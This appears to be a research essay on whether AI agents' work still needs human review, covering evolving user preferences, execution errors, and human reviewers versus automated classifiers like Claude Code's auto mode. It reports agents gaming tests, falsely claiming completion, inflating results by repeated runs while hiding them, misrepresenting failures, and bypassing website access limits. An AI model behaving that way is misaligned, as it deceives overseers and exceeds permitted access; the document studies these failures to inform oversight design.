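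Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't foreseen. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people, for instance, had required every item to be a proper noun and at first failed any output that broke this rule. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. Another participant, who had to rethink a rule about hashtags when the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

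The hashtag problem was a gap in the instructions that a good clarifying question might have exposed. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is harder to interpret. The participants may have realized their rule was too strict, or lowered their standards to fit what the model could do. If a manager comes to accept reports without refunds because the agent always leaves them out, a good assistant shouldn't conclude that the manager wants them left out.

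Shankar and colleagues suspect that people's criteria for judging outputs never fully settle, because they depend on the outputs people have seen. Their study, in which nine people worked for up to 40 minutes, was too small and short to establish this, but later studies have tested parts of the idea.

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues recruited five dietitians, five math teachers and ten people who had used such services. They read a request, wrote criteria for a good answer, then read three AI answers and revised their criteria. The dietitians wrote no criteria about clear wording before reading the answers, but an average of 4.2 afterwards. One dietitian added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling after reading an answer that recommended them.

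That dietitian probably already disapproved of those diets but hadn't thought to mention them. The researchers also asked everyone to refine or add criteria, and had no comparison group that spent the extra time thinking without seeing answers. People might therefore have thought of some of the new criteria anyway.

The study also found that experts, ordinary users and language models given the same task all began to base their criteria on features of the answers they saw, such as bulleted lists. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is drift or overfitting, where the criteria fit a few examples too closely. Seeing a result can change what people want as well as help them discover it.

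People's judgments also vary when the work stays the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate one research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other ideas written by AI. The two sets of ratings had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, too little to rule out chance, so this is better evidence of inconsistency than of drift in one direction. The researchers gave stable weight to qualities such as originality and feasibility. But when Zhang and colleagues tuned a system to the first ratings, its apparent improvement disappeared once they allowed for changes in how the researchers rated the repeated idea.

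### Wishes that arise while an agent works

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) used recordings of people doing their own work with a coding agent to build simulated users who could respond to a different agent. For each session, language models listed what the user wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what had led the user to raise it. In 23 of the 58 tasks used to compare agents, the user had at least one "reactive" wish, which the user raises only in a particular situation.

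In one session, a developer wanted a command to print its help text when someone used it without certain options. After the agent made the change, a review approved it and suggested a short message explaining why the help text appeared. The developer then asked for the message, provided it was a small change. In one replay with a new agent, the review didn't suggest the message, and the simulated developer never asked for it. In another replay with the same agent, the review did suggest it, and the simulated developer asked for it. The request therefore depended on what the agent happened to do.

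All five models met a smaller share of the users' goals on tasks with reactive wishes.

| Model | Goals met, no reactive wishes (35 tasks) | Goals met, reactive wishes (23 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71.6% | 55.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 71.9% | 46.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.5% | 43.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 51.1% |

The tasks in the last column may have been harder for other reasons. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. The goals came from the original session, so an agent could lose marks for not meeting a wish that its own replay never prompted.

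Kim and colleagues selected sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did, so 23 out of 58 doesn't mean that 40% of all coding tasks produce new preferences. Some requests that users make in reaction to a result also reflect preferences they already had. For example, a developer who asks for a fix when a test fails wanted working code from the start. On the other hand, the simulated users could ask only for things the real users had asked for, so a new agent's work could never give them a new idea.

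Looking at results also helps when the user's wishes are fixed, and the two benefits are easy to confuse. In *Asuka-Bench*, by Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), agents build websites from vague requests, such as a shopping site with a product list and a cart. Each of the 50 projects has a detailed specification that the agent doesn't see. After each round, another model tests the site in a browser, and its findings become feedback for the next round. The table shows how much of the required behavior worked, weighted by difficulty, for four models running in Claude Code.

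| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | One round with the full specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.7% | 82.4% | 89.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.7% | 80.3% | 88.1% | 68.1% |
| GLM-5 | 40.8% | 66.5% | 76.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41.3% | 60.4% | 70.1% | 54.8% |

The full specification raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's first-round score by about 12 points, but the model still fell 32 points short of a perfect score. Starting with the vague request and giving two rounds of feedback helped more than giving the full specification at the start, because the feedback addressed faulty work as well as missing information. Even after three rounds, the best combination in the study, GPT-5.4 in a harness called OpenHands, got everything right in only 52% of projects.

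Wang and colleagues justify their test by noting that many requirements become clear only when users react to an intermediate result. But the test's requirements never change, so it measures how well agents repair their work, not how well they handle new preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 100% when the researchers let it continue for eight rounds, but it might never do so with a real user who had a new idea after each version.

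When a user changes their mind, the agent also has to adjust. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, distinguish between revealing a fixed wish ("I am vegan"), revising one (Brooklyn instead of New York) and switching to a related task (booking the restaurant instead of finding it). They turned ordinary test problems into conversations with two changes of each kind, ending with exactly the original problem. By the end, the simulated users had stated everything the model needed, but GPT-5.5's accuracy still fell from 99% to 80.5% on school math problems and from 86% to 80% on software tasks. The conversations mixed all three kinds of change, so the drops aren't due to revisions alone, but they suggest that someone who has just changed a request has good reason to check the next version.

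### What a rejected plan means

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Most of those actions are probably routine, and many users may approve them out of habit. The 39% figure suggests that users read the plans, but Anthropic doesn't report why they reject them.

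Suppose the sales agent proposes to total third-quarter orders by region, and the manager rejects the plan. There are several possible reasons:

- **A misreading.** The manager wanted payments, not orders.
- **A new preference.** The manager did expect a breakdown by region but, on seeing the plan, realizes that one by product would be more useful.
- **A plain error.** The agent knows what the manager wants but proposes to use a file that contains second-quarter figures.

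The manager might also reject a sound plan to add a detail or put the job off. Anthropic's figure doesn't separate these cases, though the differences matter for the forecast. Better inference would prevent misreadings, and more capable models should make fewer errors, but neither would prevent a rejection caused by a preference the manager formed by reading the plan.

Researchers could estimate how many objections come from new preferences, rather than from misreadings or errors, by asking users to write down what they expect from a plan before they read it. An objection based on something they had written would point to a misreading or an error, while an objection to something they had expected would suggest a new preference. The method would be imperfect, because writing down expectations might lead people to form expectations they didn't have before.

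### Predicting a preference before it forms

A system could predict a preference before it forms. A person may know that a friend will love a film neither of them has seen. An assistant that had watched thousands of managers read sales reports might learn that those who get a breakdown by region usually ask for one by product, and include both. These examples don't show how accurate such predictions would be.

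*SWE-WhatIf* gives some idea of the difficulty. Sixteen people who use coding agents each provided one of their own sessions, then read replies from a simulated version of themselves as it worked with other agents. They marked 49% of the replies as "Sounds like me", 38% as "Partly" and 13% as "Not like me". Several people objected to the tone, which they found too formal. But the simulator could draw on what the person had gone on to say in the recorded session, which an assistant couldn't do.

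People's inconsistency also limits how well any system can predict their ratings. With the reliability that Zhang and colleagues measured, a system that knew every researcher's settled opinion perfectly could explain only about 59% of the variation in a single set of ratings. The stable weights researchers give to different criteria are more encouraging, because a system could learn that a researcher cares more about originality than feasibility even if it couldn't predict the score they would give on a particular day.

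A prediction can also make itself come true. If what people want depends partly on what they see, an agent that predicts a manager's interest in regions and shows a regional chart may create that interest. If it had predicted an interest in products and shown those first, the manager might have come to prefer them, and that prediction would have looked correct too. A high approval rate would then be poor evidence that the agent had found the better option. To find out which option is better, the agent would have to show some managers the alternative.

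### Showing drafts and offering versions

An agent can also let preferences form early, before mistakes become expensive. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained small models to do this with simulated users whose wishes become more specific as a conversation goes on. A user might begin by wanting a poem about an animal, with a pet and then a cat as more specific wishes to discover. Let I be the wishes the user has formed, and R(I) the more specific wishes within reach. After a reply from the assistant,

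new I = old I ∪ {wishes in R(old I) that the reply satisfies or asks about directly}.

The simulated users can ask only for things they already know they want. An open question such as "What type of pet?" therefore doesn't help a user who hasn't yet realized they want a cat, but a draft about a cat can. Replies that come close also get some credit, since people learn from seeing what they don't want. When the researchers prompted two models that hadn't been trained for this task to help users discover their wishes, Llama mostly asked questions the users couldn't answer, while Qwen offered concrete options and did better. Training raised Qwen's score for discovering wishes in creative writing from 39.0 to 45.2 out of 100.

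The simulation assumes that open questions fail, so it can't show that they fail with real people. In a study with 75 people writing stories, poems or essays, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the ordinary model. If each group had about 25 people, the difference is one person. A more useful finding for the forecast is that people genuinely reversed a preference in only 4 of the 75 conversations. They mostly became more specific about what they wanted, so an assistant that got the general direction right would seldom have had to start again. But these were short, low-stakes writing tasks, and people may behave differently when working on a company's accounts.

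The earlier cost rule can show what a draft is worth. Let n be the chance that looking at the work gives the user a new wish, and let G be the value of satisfying it. For an agent that always reads the original request correctly, review is worth its cost when

e × d × L + n × G > c.

Suppose an error would cost $500 (L) and the other figures are as before: a 3% chance of an execution error (e), a 60% catch rate (d) and a $20 review (c). Catching errors is worth 0.03 × 0.6 × $500 = $9, which is less than the review costs. If one review in ten also gives the manager an idea worth $150, that adds an average of $15 per review, and the total of $24 makes the review worthwhile. A manager who skipped the reviews would lose that $15 without noticing, because the ideas would never have occurred to them.

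Now suppose the agent first shows the manager a rough mock-up that takes $3 of the manager's time to read. If it prompts the same ideas, the manager gains the $15 early, and reviewing the finished report is again worth only $9. Cheap mock-ups could therefore make some output reviews unnecessary, which is consistent with the forecast. But a mock-up with invented figures can't show the manager that refunds were unusually large this quarter. If the manager would care about refunds only after seeing the real figures, that preference can't form until the agent has done the work.

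The agent could instead finish several versions and let the manager pick one. That is still human review, because a person examines the work before anyone relies on it. It may well be quicker and more pleasant than looking for mistakes, but it serves a different purpose. A manager choosing between a regional report and a product report will find out which is more useful, but each report may count the same invoice twice. The choice also depends on which versions the agent offers and how it presents them, since people can rank options differently when they compare them side by side than when they judge each one alone.

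### Wanting to make the choice

Some people may want to decide for themselves even if the system would have chosen the same thing. Few managers care who picks the font for a routine invoice, but many people would feel differently about a wedding speech or the name of their company. Part of what they value is having made the choice themselves, which even an accurate prediction would not give them.

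There is little direct evidence of how much people value this when working with AI agents. One participant in *SWE-WhatIf* preferred an agent that "listened to what I had to say" to one that kept proposing its own ideas, but the preferred agent may also have done better work. Kim and colleagues warn that agents that make decisions without inviting feedback may reduce people's control over their work and erode their skills. They give the example of an agent that books an efficient trip but leaves out unconventional options the traveler would have enjoyed. They argue for this risk but don't measure it, and many travelers would be glad to have the trip booked for them.

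Wanting to make a decision oneself is also a preference, and a system could learn when a user has it. An assistant that understood its user perfectly would book some trips without asking and leave the decision on others to the user. For trips the user wants to decide on, understanding the user better would be a reason to keep human review.

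## Errors that remain when the request is understood

An agent that never misreads a request can still fail at the task. The 3% chance of this in the earlier sales manager examples was invented, and real agents fail more often on hard work. In *AM-Bench*, agents failed in 23.5% of runs even when their instructions included everything they needed to know.

An agent that understands a request can still make three kinds of error. It may fail at the work, for example by leaving a region out of the report. It may pass a test without achieving the test's purpose. If the manager asks for totals that match the accounting system, the agent can make them match by adding a line called "adjustment". Or it may break a limit it knew about, for example by taking clients' addresses from a folder the manager told it not to open. The manager could spot the missing region in the report, but might have to look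 at the calculations to question the adjustment. The manager would find out about the folder only from a record of what the agent did.

### Work that fails

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, tested AI models on 100 changes to real software projects. Engineers who knew the projects wrote the requests, solved them themselves and designed the grading. The rules banned tasks that depended on facts found nowhere in the project's files, so a failure is seldom the fault of the request. (Some may still be intent errors, because the models had to work out a project's unwritten conventions from its code.)

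Each task has a list of checks, typically ten, with weights that add up to 1. A change normally scores the total weight of the checks it passes. Two further rules reflect the judgment of a maintainer, the person who decides what goes into a project. If the change lacks something essential, its score can't exceed a cap, such as 0.6. If it does something no maintainer would accept, such as altering the project's own tests, it scores zero, though only 14 of the tasks use this rule.

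Seven models attempted each task five times in October 2026.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
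| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The average score includes credit for partly finished work, but someone who merges a change without reviewing it needs the whole change to be right. Even the best model got everything right in only about a quarter of its runs. Models would do better on ordinary requests, because these tasks were chosen for being hard for current models.

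Claude Opus 5.5 got full credit on 47 tasks in at least one of five attempts, but on only 9 of them in all five. On the other 38, it could make the change but didn't do so reliably. Picking the best of the five attempts on every task would have raised its average score from 67.3% to 80.9%. That is a large gain from checking alone, though the checker doesn't have to be a person.

Office work has similar problems. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave six models tasks from their own workplace, Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees' work. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have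 misled anyone who read only the conclusions.

An agent can also understand a research question well and still not answer it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the researchers who wrote them to grade the results. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But the agents tested these ideas on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

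The original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample, but GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when the researchers gave it one of the questions.

The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human graders raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

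### Passing the test but missing the purpose

People who delegate work often try it on a few examples and assume the rest is fine. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is safe. Coding agents had to build new agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs, or add features to existing ones. They got a written requirement and two example cases to try their work on. Six hidden cases then tested the finished product, including points that the requirement stated but the examples didn't cover. In a third group of tasks, the coding agents had to raise a working agent's score on an existing benchmark.

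Of the five models in the main comparison, the best averaged 19.1 out of 100 at building agents and 31.6 at adding features. In the third group, no model closed more than 5% of the gap to a perfect score. Results were much better on the cases the coding agents could see.

| Work tested | Visible cases | Hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 newly built agents that did best on visible cases | 90 or more | 9.9 |
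| One set of added features, by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 28.3 |
| Average gain on existing benchmarks | 13.1 | 1.8 |
| All ten building tasks, repeated with more time per case | 70.3 | 31.5 |

Some drop is natural because the hidden cases cover more of the requirement. The first row also exaggerates the drop, since it includes only the runs that looked best on the visible cases. The last row avoids that problem, and the score still fell by more than half. (The models in the main comparison, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, were no longer the newest.)

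Wang and colleagues identify three causes. The first is that the coding agents fitted their work to the examples, and one wrote the two visible cases into its program. Lack of information doesn't explain this, because in eight of its ten runs at adding features, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received feedback during development about a specific requirement that its work violated, and the finished product still violated it.

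Another cause is code that looks complete but doesn't work. Of 270 test runs of newly built agents, 58% failed basic validity checks, mostly because the program crashed or ran out of time. With the weakest model excluded, an AI judge that rated the quality of the code without running it gave an average of 44.2 to agents that scored zero on the hidden cases and 45.8 to those that scored above zero. A reviewer who reads code without running it might therefore catch few of these failures.

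The last cause is false claims of completion. The researchers compared 61 final reports with the records of the work and found nine in which the agent claimed to have completed something but the records contradicted it. None of the reports in which an agent admitted partial failure contained such a claim. A manager could reasonably take an agent's word that a job is unfinished but should be slower to believe that it is done.

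A report can also mislead without saying anything false. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for training language models. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's method brought no improvement.

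Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary from run to run by chance, so the best of many runs will look good even if the method does nothing. For example, if scores typically vary by one point around their average, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above it. The models' transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores, and Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol didn't mention them. Both described their methods in detail but didn't disclose that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed from earlier work or both.

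Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Either way, understanding the request better would not have helped much, since the models knew that the repeats didn't improve the method. OpenAI has acknowledged a related problem. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that Sol scored a record 88.8 on a benchmark of command-line work, but that OpenAI's documentation said the model sometimes cheats.

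Misleading reports make review slower or less reliable. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also failed, but they reported that their own reviewer had rated the papers a "Weak Reject", and the researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. A manager could set such a paper aside in minutes, whereas Epoch's researchers had to check every result they received. In the earlier cost rule, a misleading report either raises the cost of a review, c, because the reviewer has to redo the checks, or lowers the share of errors caught, d, because the reviewer believes it.

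### Breaking a known limit

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have taken on real servers and websites, including some websites of US government agencies. For example, it submitted a sensitive form and reached data that was supposed to require a fee or special access. Two of the four kinds of behavior Anthropic lists involved working around a restriction. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

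These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. In *AM-Bench*, agents broke a limit in 1.3% of runs even when the instructions spelled out every limit. At that rate, a firm that delegated 1,000 jobs would have a limit broken in about 13 of them.

An agent that truly understood its user could still do this, because a user's intent includes some limits but many restrictions protect someone else. If the manager would be happy to get market data without paying for it, an agent that cared only about what the manager wanted would have no reason to stop. In an assessment of earlier and more serious incidents, Anthropic named "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, as one of two recurring problems.

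Agents can also lose track of a limit during a long job. Kirgis and colleagues set rules for how long the agents' papers could be and how much time to spend on exploration. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules early on but later ignored them, and both papers ran past the nine-page limit. The researchers partly blame the way the harness shortens an agent's history when it gets too long, which can weaken earlier instructions. An extra page does little harm, but an agent could similarly lose track of an instruction never to email former clients.

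Reviewing the output is a poor way to catch such breaches. If the sales agent takes addresses from a forbidden folder, the report will look the same. The manager would need to approve the action beforehand, read the agent's log, or rely on a harness that blocks access to the folder.

### How small errors add up

Long jobs give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability r, and the steps are independent, a job of n steps succeeds with probability

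P(success) = rⁿ.

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step succeeds at a 100-step job 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it could make only about one error per 10,000 steps.

This calculation assumes that errors in different steps are unrelated and that a single error ruins the job. If errors cluster in the same jobs, more jobs succeed. In the extreme case, every step goes wrong in one job out of 100 and no step goes wrong in the other 99. Each step is still 99% reliable, and 99% of jobs succeed.

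Repairs matter more in practice. Suppose an agent notices and fixes a share s of its mistakes before they do any damage. The chance that a step leaves behind an uncorrected mistake is then (1 − r) × (1 − s), so

P(success) = [1 − (1 − r)(1 − s)]ⁿ.

For 100 steps at 99% reliability, the results are as follows.

| Share of mistakes the agent repairs | Chance that the job succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
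| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent that makes a mistake in most of its 100-step jobs can therefore still deliver good work in nearly all of them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* provides some evidence that the simple formula doesn't describe real agents. With 99% reliability per step and no repairs, GPT-6 Astra's typical run of 33 steps would succeed 72% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5's typical run of 160 steps only 20%. But the two models got full credit about equally often. They may differ in reliability per step, but the number of steps also had little relation to the score among runs by the same model. Some of the extra steps in long runs are presumably checks and repairs.

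Agents are good at repairing mistakes that produce an obvious symptom. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, one agent fixed four rented machines that kept crashing. Subagents (helpers assigned part of the work) invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. But neither main agent recovered from choosing a weak research direction, which never caused a crash or an inconsistent number. Astra's experiment at Epoch did produce a symptom, blank answers, but Astra misinterpreted it.

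The newest models seem better at noticing this kind of problem. The newsletter Import AI describes a test in which an agent has to use a simulator to measure the properties of an unknown material, without being told that the simulator may be wrong. When the simulator left out some of the real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning settings.

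An agent that repairs its own work, fixing every crash and every sum that doesn't add up, will mostly leave reviewers with mistakes that have no obvious symptoms. These may be harder for a person to spot too.

### How quickly execution errors are falling

The main reply to this evidence is that it will soon be out of date. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *Automating AI Research* (Import AI, 2026) reports that this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by spring 2026. Progress may have sped up since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR report on Anthropic that estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024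 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

Models can become reliable at a task within months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within half a year, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Benchmarks can hide this progress when researchers choose tasks that current models fail, as Vrdoljak and colleagues did, because scores will be low however good the models have become at other tasks.

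But a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a model with a 50% success rate on 12-hour tasks will reach 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes. To reach 99% on eight-hour tasks, the length of task it can complete half the time would have to double between five and six times. These figures are rough because agents can repair some mistakes, so the risk isn't constant.

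Under the cost rule, cutting execution errors from 3% to 0.3% in the original example would raise the threshold for review only from about $425 to about $631, because the agent would still misread 5% of requests. Perfect understanding alone would raise it to about $1,111. With both improvements, the threshold would rise to about $11,111, and most routine work would no longer be worth reviewing for errors. The forecast therefore depends on agents becoming much more reliable at carrying out work as well as at understanding what people want.

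Different kinds of execution error can fall at different rates. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about twice as high as Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but a similar share of its runs triggered the zero rule (2.2%, compared with 2.0% and 1.8%). Across all seven models, 80 runs triggered the rule, which is 2.3% of the total but about one in six of the runs on the 14 tasks that used it. Some of these runs broke the project's existing tests by accident, and the numbers for each model are small. The results still suggest that a model can get much better at the work without getting better at avoiding things a maintainer would never accept.

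## Human reviewers compared with automatic checks

Even capable agents sometimes do things their users would never accept, and human review is supposed to catch these errors. How much people would lose by giving up review depends on how many errors reviewers catch now and on what replaces the reviewers.

### What people catch when they approve commands

Claude Code asks its user before it runs most commands in manual mode. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are routine, so the approval rate doesn't measure whether people would notice a dangerous one. Testing that requires showing them a dangerous command.

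Anthropic compared human reviewers with an automatic check in an experiment it published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier, a second AI model, approves or blocks actions in place of the user.

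The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that auto mode had allowed.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, less than one percentage point more than auto mode blocked alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it let through, so the commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

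The earlier cost rule shows how this changes the value of a person's approval. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewing a request takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time. Without auto mode, reviewing is worthwhile if a dangerous command would do more than about $736 of damage. With auto mode, the threshold rises to about $17,550. The dollar amounts depend on invented numbers, but their ratio, 143 ÷ 6 or about 24, comes from the experiment.

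The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the general rate at which people catch dangerous commands. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and a developer whose customer database was at risk might read more carefully. The experiment also didn't include a group told to examine every command. It compares the classifier with people clicking through requests, which is fair only if users normally do that.

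Many users seem to review very little. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These users were doing their own work, which answers one objection to the experiment, but they had also chosen their own settings. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* suggests manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar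 code, where serious mistakes may be more likely regardless of who approves the commands.

### Code reviewers who approve more over time

Approving a command takes seconds, whereas a code reviewer reads finished work and can send it back. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined whether this kind of review is more reliable. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents for public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025. The researchers sorted the reviews into ten groups by how many such reviews the person had already done.

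| | Least experience | Most experience |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The remaining reviews contained comments but no decision. Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews and found that 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

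Yu and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern best: people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. Approvals of changes written by humans in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. Approvals of agents' work rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, as one would expect if the reviewers themselves had changed. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but they attribute this mostly to longer queues, not more careful reading.

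Better code could still explain part of the rise. The four agents that supplied nearly all the changes received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure code quality directly. If the code contained fewer faults, even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve more of it, request fewer changes and comment less. Reviewers who assigned work to the agents may also have learned from experience which jobs to give them and how to describe those jobs, which would have improved the code. Researchers could separate these explanations by planting known faults in code changes and checking whether experienced reviewers miss more of them, much as Anthropic did with commands.

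### Showing reviewers the consequences

Some reviewers approve harmful actions because the request doesn't show what is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by comparing the file's contents with the user's original instruction.

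In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues reported an experiment in which 80 volunteers decided whether to approve such requests. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four displays. Half the requests were unsafe. The most elaborate display stated the combined effect in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor.

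| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but it is less certain that organizing the same facts around the consequence helped further. After statistical adjustment, volunteers approved unsafe requests 7.9 points less often with that display than with the full log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points less often to 3.8 points more often. In the hardest cases, where a violation depended on several linked steps, volunteers still approved 7 of 30 requests with each display.

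The better displays also take longer to read. Someone who approves 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the consequence display and 27 minutes with the short description.

Even with the short description, these volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them reason to look for trouble. In ordinary use, perhaps one request in a thousand might be dangerous, and Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to be the main risk under those conditions. A display that helps alert reviewers may help much less when someone is on their eightieth request of the day.

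The software that produces the consequence display can also block actions without consulting anyone, because it keeps a record of where each file came from. In a separate test on small open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues ran two agents through 120 situations designed to provoke forbidden actions. Blocking cut the number of runs with such actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software decide the clear cases and sending a person only those where it lacks evidence. Reviewers would then get fewer requests, and a larger share of them would deserve attention.

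### A classifier that judges each action

Auto mode is a commercial version of this idea. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original version, in which the agent could read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check by the classifier. For most other actions, such as running shell commands or contacting outside services, the classifier first made a quick yes-or-no check that erred toward blocking. If that check flagged the action, the classifier reasoned about it at greater length before deciding. The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't persuade it to make a bad decision.

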